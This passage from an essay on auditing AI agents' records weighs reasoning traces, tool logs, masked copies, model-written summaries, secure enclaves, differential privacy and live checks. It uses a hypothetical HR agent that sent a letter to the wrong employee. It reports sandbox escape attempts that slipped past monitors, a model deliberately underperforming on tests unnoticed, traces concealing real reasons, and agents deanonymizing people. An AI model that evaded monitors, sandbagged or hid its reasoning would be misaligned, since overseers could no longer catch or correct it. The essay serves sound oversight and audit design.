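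### Would disclosure rules lead companies to record less?

Nobody appears to have measured whether disclosure rules make companies record less, so any prediction is conjecture. But the companies have different options, and some predictions are more likely to be right than others.

The firm that employs Ana did not build the model and can't retrain it, but it can change how long it keeps the records. Its lawyers could cut that period from a year to 30 days in an afternoon. Shorter retention is the most likely response because it is cheap, it is often lawful until the firm expects a lawsuit, and the firm can describe it as protecting its staff's privacy. It destroys tool logs as well as traces. A rule that entitles overseers to existing records without setting a minimum retention period encourages firms to shorten retention.

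The model's supplier decides what form the traces take, and it could save money by training its models to reason more briefly, whether or not anyone demanded disclosure. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* explains that traces might stop reflecting the model's actual reasoning if a developer directly optimized them to be shorter or more readable. A disclosure rule that asked for "clear and concise" traces could therefore make them less reliable as evidence of that reasoning. A legislator might well write such a rule, because raw traces are long and tedious to read.

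The supplier could also build models that do more of their reasoning without text. Astra already uses a small amount of "recurrent depth", a design that runs the model's internal computation through some of its layers repeatedly. OpenAI believes this has barely affected monitorability so far. Better performance is reason enough to use the design, and nothing suggests that OpenAI chose it to avoid auditors. Disclosure rules would add another reason, though probably a weak one, because the supplier is rarely the company that disclosure would embarrass.

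OpenAI's redaction of the ChatGPT logs is the closest evidence that compelled disclosure leads an operator to make its records less useful. OpenAI redacted copies after the order, and the originals survived. If a company instead responded by recording less, a judge could not restore the missing information.

Companies also have reasons to keep full traces. Engineers need them to repair failures, and a firm whose agent checked both employees' files before sending the letter would want to prove it. A reader's comment on Baker's study, in *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, suggests that business customers might prefer true reasoning that sounds bad to false reasoning that sounds good, because true reasoning lets them spot mistakes. Customers may change their minds once their lawyers receive a demand for the archive.

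Rules could counter the temptation to record less. A regulator could set a minimum retention period for sampled runs and treat a missing trace at least as unfavorably as one that reflects badly on the supplier. It could also ask suppliers to report how much their models can do without writing out their reasoning, so that agents that leave no trace give their suppliers no advantage over those with agents that can be checked.

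### Traces against tool logs

Some researchers in the industry support preserving traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, calls readable reasoning a unique opportunity for safety. It accepts that some misbehavior would go unnoticed, and recommends using traces alongside other methods because the opportunity might not last. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) makes a legal version of the case, arguing that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize it. It starts from the summer's attacks by AI agents, including the one on Hugging Face, where investigators with only the tool calls could easily have mistaken the agents' motive.

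Others would put more weight on what an agent did. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that an agent must act to cause harm, and that a monitor can see most destructive actions without reading the reasoning. Such monitors worked better on Astra than on earlier models. A tool log also has an advantage in court, because experts who disagree about whether a sentence in a trace reflects the model's real reason would still agree that the mail server delivered the letter to Ana.

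Yet the sandbox results are evidence against relying on actions alone, since nearly half of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts got past a monitor that did so. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex operations, so tool logs seem weakest when a harmful action is short and looks routine, like sending a letter.

The two kinds of record also fail in different places, which is the best argument for combining them. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said that monitors with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions still worked reliably. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Both statements can be true if the combined monitor still reliably catches the faults OpenAI worries about most, but an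 auditor should not assume that it also catches small ones reliably.

OpenAI now runs such a monitor on every use of Astra that involves tools, including use by outside customers. If the HR agent ran on Astra, OpenAI's software would already have processed Pike's note along with the rest of the run. Her employer could then hardly call automated reading of the records an unprecedented intrusion, although it could still object to a second organization doing it.

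For an overseer, the choice between the records depends on what they are trying to find out.

| Question about the HR agent | Better evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the letter? | Tool log and mail server | An agent may have altered its own log |
| Did the agent check with the manager? | Tool log | A check outside the logged tools would not appear |
| Why did it choose Ana? | Trace, with the memory it loaded | The trace may omit the real reason |
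| How often do letters go astray? | Outcomes, such as complaints and returned letters | Some recipients never complain |
| Did it deliberately do badly in the auditor's test? | Neither alone; compare results across many tests | A consistent pattern of failure could look like inability |

OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed, could underperform on a test without its monitors noticing, and the company concluded that it would probably be unable to catch a model that tried this covertly. An agent that does badly on purpose takes no suspicious action, so its reasoning trace would be the main clue. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in this situation.

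OpenAI is somewhat reassured by another test, in which Astra had to solve a math problem secretly while working on something else. A monitor with full access caught it every time, which suggests that the model cannot yet hide complex reasoning inside innocent text. *Astra is hard to monitor* replies that a trace can help with a bad plan without revealing it. Someone plotting a revolution can write useful train times in a notebook that the police will read. Similarly, the Reyes trace might accurately list the two employees' start dates, job titles and office locations, but never mention the stored line about Ana leaving that decided the choice.

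An investigator with only the trace would find nothing wrong with that list. One who also had the tool log and the memory file could see that the agent loaded the line about Ana just before it chose her, and could rerun the task without that line. If the letter went to Tom in most of the reruns, Ana would have strong evidence that the line caused the agent to choose her, even though the model never wrote that down.

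## Auditing without handing over the records

To trace the misdirected letter to one stored line about Ana, an auditor needs the tool log, the memory file and a rerun. Many of an auditor's questions are simpler. For example, the firm could report how often the HR agent chooses between employees with similar names without letting any outsider read Joan Pike's medical note. The firm could give the auditor a masked copy of the records, have a model summarize them, let the auditor run approved queries on them in a secure environment, or run checks alongside the agent as it works. With a masked copy, a version of the text still leaves the firm.

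### Masked copies

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with names and other direct identifiers removed. A month later, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reported using widely available AI tools with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications. Some of those links identified the person interviewed. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also confirmed the identities of six scientists. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), an AI agent named 11 scientists, though two of the transcripts partly contradicted their matches.

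In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) then tried all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number of identifiable people could be higher, because outsiders can confirm a match only where public evidence supports it. To measure success against known answers, they generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Masking the names of people, places and organizations did little to prevent this. In a sample of transcripts that models had identified before masking, 85.3% were still identified by at least one model afterward.

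Those people had public web pages about themselves, and Pike may have none. In a more comparable test, Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from at most 12 users, and it correctly named one user. A stranger with a masked copy of the HR agent's logs would probably fail to name Pike, but her colleagues would recognize her at once. An auditor's chances of naming her fall somewhere in between, and a staff list would improve them.

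The auditor's software might identify her without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave models an ordinary analysis task and two small tables, one anonymized, with a single person in common. Claude 4.5 matched that person across the tables in 70% to 80% of cases and GPT-5 in 25% or fewer. An instruction to protect privacy reduced the rate to 7% or less, though the models completed slightly fewer tasks. An auditor who uses AI to read masked logs should include such an instruction and keep the staff list away from the model.

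A masked copy gives the auditor more information than the other methods because it preserves the order of events and most of the reasoning. The auditor has to trust whoever did the masking, and will miss any fault that depends on a masked detail, such as a shared surname. Wen and Li found that replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but an auditor could hardly base a finding on a log that contains invented facts.

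### Summaries written by a model

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. For each conversation in a sample, Claude answers a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user was working on. The system groups similar answers, Claude writes a short description of each group, and the system drops groups with too few users or conversations. Researchers see only the descriptions and the counts.

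Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that opened this system to teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each team wrote its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations. METR's conversations came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so its study is the closest of the three to an audit of agent records. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations in its sample, and nobody had to read an individual conversation to establish this.

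Mistakes are hard to catch under this arrangement because a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and the researchers cannot open a conversation to check. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's data. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions. The appendix also warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. An auditor who asked what the HR agent did wrong in each run could therefore get 12,500 reported faults a year.

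The system also hides rare events by design. If the smallest group it reports has 50 conversations and the agent misdirects 25 letters a year, those letters will not appear as their own category. The system may instead include them in a larger group such as "sending personnel letters".

Anthropic's staff reviewed the results before release and redacted or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study. They withheld descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards. Withholding them is sensible when Anthropic also planned to publish the data, but a safety auditor would want to see those descriptions first. An auditor who relies on summaries has to trust the operator's sample, model and editing. In an audit of Claude, the model would also be describing its own conduct.

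The privacy of these summaries is in dispute. *Clio* (2024), the original paper, acknowledged that personal details might survive if several safeguards failed together. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this on its own copy of the system, with invented medical chats mixed into 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker could add text to the collection and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker learned the target's illness in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong. The 65% figure was for Qwen, an open model. With Claude models, the success rate was 17%, and it fell to 2% when the collection grew to 100,000 chats, even though the attacker then knew five symptoms. Clio's automated privacy check also flagged none of 163 summaries that revealed an illness.

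Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks examining the results of Anthropic's pilot, at the company's request, and could not identify any user. Anthropic accepts that somebody could plant conversations but thinks this would take far more effort than the reward would justify, partly because it announces the sampling period only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

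For a service with as much traffic as Claude, Anthropic probably has the better argument. An HR agent is much more exposed because it has only 12,500 runs a year and anyone who emails the HR manager can put text into its records. A firm that wants to give its auditor summaries should therefore have a person check them for details about individuals rather than rely on a model's approval.

### Queries in a secure enclave

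A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts the data it processes, so that even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. The hardware also produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside, which lets each side check what will happen to its data before sending any.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety prompts from MLCommons, an organization that runs AI benchmarks. Google did not see the prompts, and the evaluators did not see the model's weights. They ran a second test with Singapore's AI safety institute. Code runs in the enclave only if both sides approve it. Either side may hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The evaluators receive aggregate scores.

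Hiding the audit code from the firm matters because the firm could tell from a query what the auditor suspects and respond by logging less. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticizes an earlier design in which the model's owner had to view and approve all the audit code.

The Google pilot protected test prompts and model weights, so it applies to an agent's records only by analogy. OpenMined, whose software the pilot used, has also worked with data about people. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes OpenMined's trial program for researchers who study Reddit data and its support for joint analyses by the American, Canadian and Italian statistical agencies.

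An auditor who uses an enclave must trust the cloud company and the chip maker not to collude. In the pilot, Google supplied both the cloud and the model, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip makers' honesty. An auditor should prefer a cloud that the operator does not own.

An enclave can prove which software ran, but not that the operator loaded every record. The firm could leave out the Reyes run and the enclave would correctly count the rest. To guard against this, the logging system could send the auditor a short code each night, calculated from that day's records. At the audit, the enclave would recalculate the codes, and a mismatch would show that somebody had removed or changed a record. The auditor would learn practically nothing about Pike from the codes. They would not help if the system had failed to log a run.

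Even a correct answer can reveal something about one person. Suppose the auditor asks how many runs opened a medical note and gets 41, then asks how many did so outside Pike's team and gets 40. The auditor now knows that one run opened a note connected with her team, which may have only three members.

Differential privacy limits what such answers reveal by adding random noise to them. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of records *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of possible answers *S*,

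Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε gives more privacy but a less accurate answer. For a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, one run can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the noise stays within about 6 of zero 95% of the time. The auditor's two answers might be 38 and 43, which reveal almost nothing about Pike's team. A true count of 25 misdirected letters would usually come out between 19 and 31, which is accurate enough to show that the firm has a problem.

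That guarantee protects one run, but Pike may appear in many. If she appeared in 40, protecting her to the same degree would take 40 times as much noise. The answer could then be off by 240, making a count of 25 letters useless. Annamalai and colleagues note a similar limit in URANIA, a differentially private alternative to Clio that protects single conversations rather than everything a user has written. URANIA still resisted their attack better than Clio's automated privacy check did. With ε at 25, which is very weak protection, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. This added protection made the summaries less useful.

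### What auditors lose with less data

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how restricting data affects an audit's conclusions. It simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending after release on parole in Georgia and the other predicting public health coverage in New York. Each audit tested whether the model treated Black and white people differently. The study compared three kinds of access and counted an estimate as reliable if it fell within the range that the full audit data gave.

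| What the auditor receives | What caused errors | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Totals of right and wrong predictions for each group, with differential privacy | Very strong noise, or a small sample | Misleading results unlikely with 1,000 people if ε was at least 0.5, or with more than 5,000 if it was at least 0.05 |
| Individual records with the model's predictions | Small samples and missing data | With 70% of the records removed, 68% of estimates were reliable; with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group, 72% were |
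| Individual records without predictions, so that the auditor has to build a copy of the model | The same problems, plus the records used up in building the copy | With 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group, 25% of estimates were reliable |

Small samples could reverse the apparent direction of a disparity. When the parole model had a true gap of seven percentage points to the disadvantage of Black people, more than 10% of 1,000-person samples and 25% of 500-person samples suggested that it disadvantaged white people. Removing an important input from the records before running the model on them tended to make a large disparity look smaller.

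The researchers also tried synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. Synthetic data consistently hid disparities, and one widely used generator made every model look fair. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that privacy and reliable audits are compatible, but that totals should supplement access to individual records rather than replace it. In a shorter account, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), they recommend secure environments as a compromise, because auditors can ask new questions there without removing the data.

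The study concerns models that make yes-or-no predictions, while an HR agent takes many steps and can fail at any of them. The study's warning about synthetic data probably applies even more strongly to agents, because a generator that imitates typical office mail would be unlikely to reproduce the coincidence of two employees named Reyes and a misleading line in memory. The finding on totals is more encouraging. An auditor could reasonably use noisy counts to check whether letters are misdirected more often for one group of employees than another, although 25 errors a year might be too few for that comparison.

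### Checks beside the running agent

Checks can also run while the agent works, so that the auditor receives a list of broken rules but none of the text. *AudAgent*, by Zheng, Chen and Hu, describes such a tool. Several language models translate a written privacy policy into rules, and the tool keeps the rules that enough of the models agree on. It then looks for personal data in what the agent receives and sends. For each item, it checks how the agent obtained it, whether the task needed it, who received it and how long the agent kept it. The tool can also block a transfer that would break a rule.

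Zheng and colleagues asked agents built on four companies' models to handle a US Social Security number. All four refused to enter it into a web search tool. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, the Claude and Gemini agents used it, the DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. None of the companies' privacy policies had an explicit rule for these numbers. Once the researchers added one, AudAgent detected and blocked every attempt to send the number. These models are old now, but newer ones could also misjudge a tool with a misleading description.

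An auditor who receives only the alerts learns what type of data went to whom, which is less intrusive than any of the other methods. But AudAgent would probably have let Tom's letter go to Ana, because the letter contained a name and ordinary business text and the agent sent it through the firm's own mail system. The tool also counts data as relevant to a task if it turns up again later in the run. Pike's diagnosis could pass that test just because the software resends the history at each step. Like other detectors of personal data, AudAgent would probably also miss a guess that she "sounds too ill to return".

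The firm could write a better rule that holds a letter until the manager has chosen between employees with similar names. That rule would have stopped the letter before Ana saw it, whereas the other three methods can only find the mistake afterwards. However, somebody has to think of the rule first, and the rule cannot find mistakes made before the firm introduced it.

AudAgent is meant for people who want to monitor their own agents, so its design relies on the operator wanting it to work. A firm under audit could switch it off for some runs. The auditor should therefore compare the number of runs the tool checked with a separate count, such as one taken from the model supplier's bills.

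### Which questions need the full trace

The table shows how far each method could answer five questions about the HR agent.

| Question | Masked copy | Model-written summary | Approved query | Live check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What kinds of task does the agent do? | Yes, but slowly | Yes | If the log labels tasks | No |
| How often does it choose between similar names without asking? | Yes, if labels show that names are similar | Not if cases are rare | Yes | Yes, once the rule exists |
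| Does it send medical details outside HR? | If the masking keeps the type of data | Only if it happens often | If software can recognize the details | Yes, with the same limit |
| Why did it send Tom's letter to Ana? | Partly | No | No | No |
| Does it have a fault that nobody has thought of? | If a reader notices it | If it is common | No | No |

To answer the fourth question, the auditor needs the full trace of that run, with the tool log and the memory the agent loaded. A query could show that the agent had loaded a memory entry about Ana, but not what the entry contained or whether the model mentioned it in its reasoning. Even so, the auditor would need to see only that run and the session in which the agent stored the entry.

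To answer the fifth question, somebody has to read runs that no query has selected. A random sample of 300 runs would very probably include a fault that affects one run in 100, but has only a 45% chance of including one that affects one in 500.

An audit of the HR agent could combine these methods. The auditor would first run the query about similar names on all 12,500 runs in an enclave. If it matched 60 runs, the auditor would read those in full on the firm's machine, except for any legal advice, and read 300 others chosen at random. At ten minutes a run, that would take about 60 hours and expose less than 3% of the year's runs. The auditor would see Pike's note, because the query would match the run that sent the letter, but most other employees' private messages would stay unread.

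The audit contract should entitle the auditor to open any run that matches a query. Otherwise the firm could allow the query, learn from the number of matches that it had a problem, and refuse to show the auditor the matching runs.
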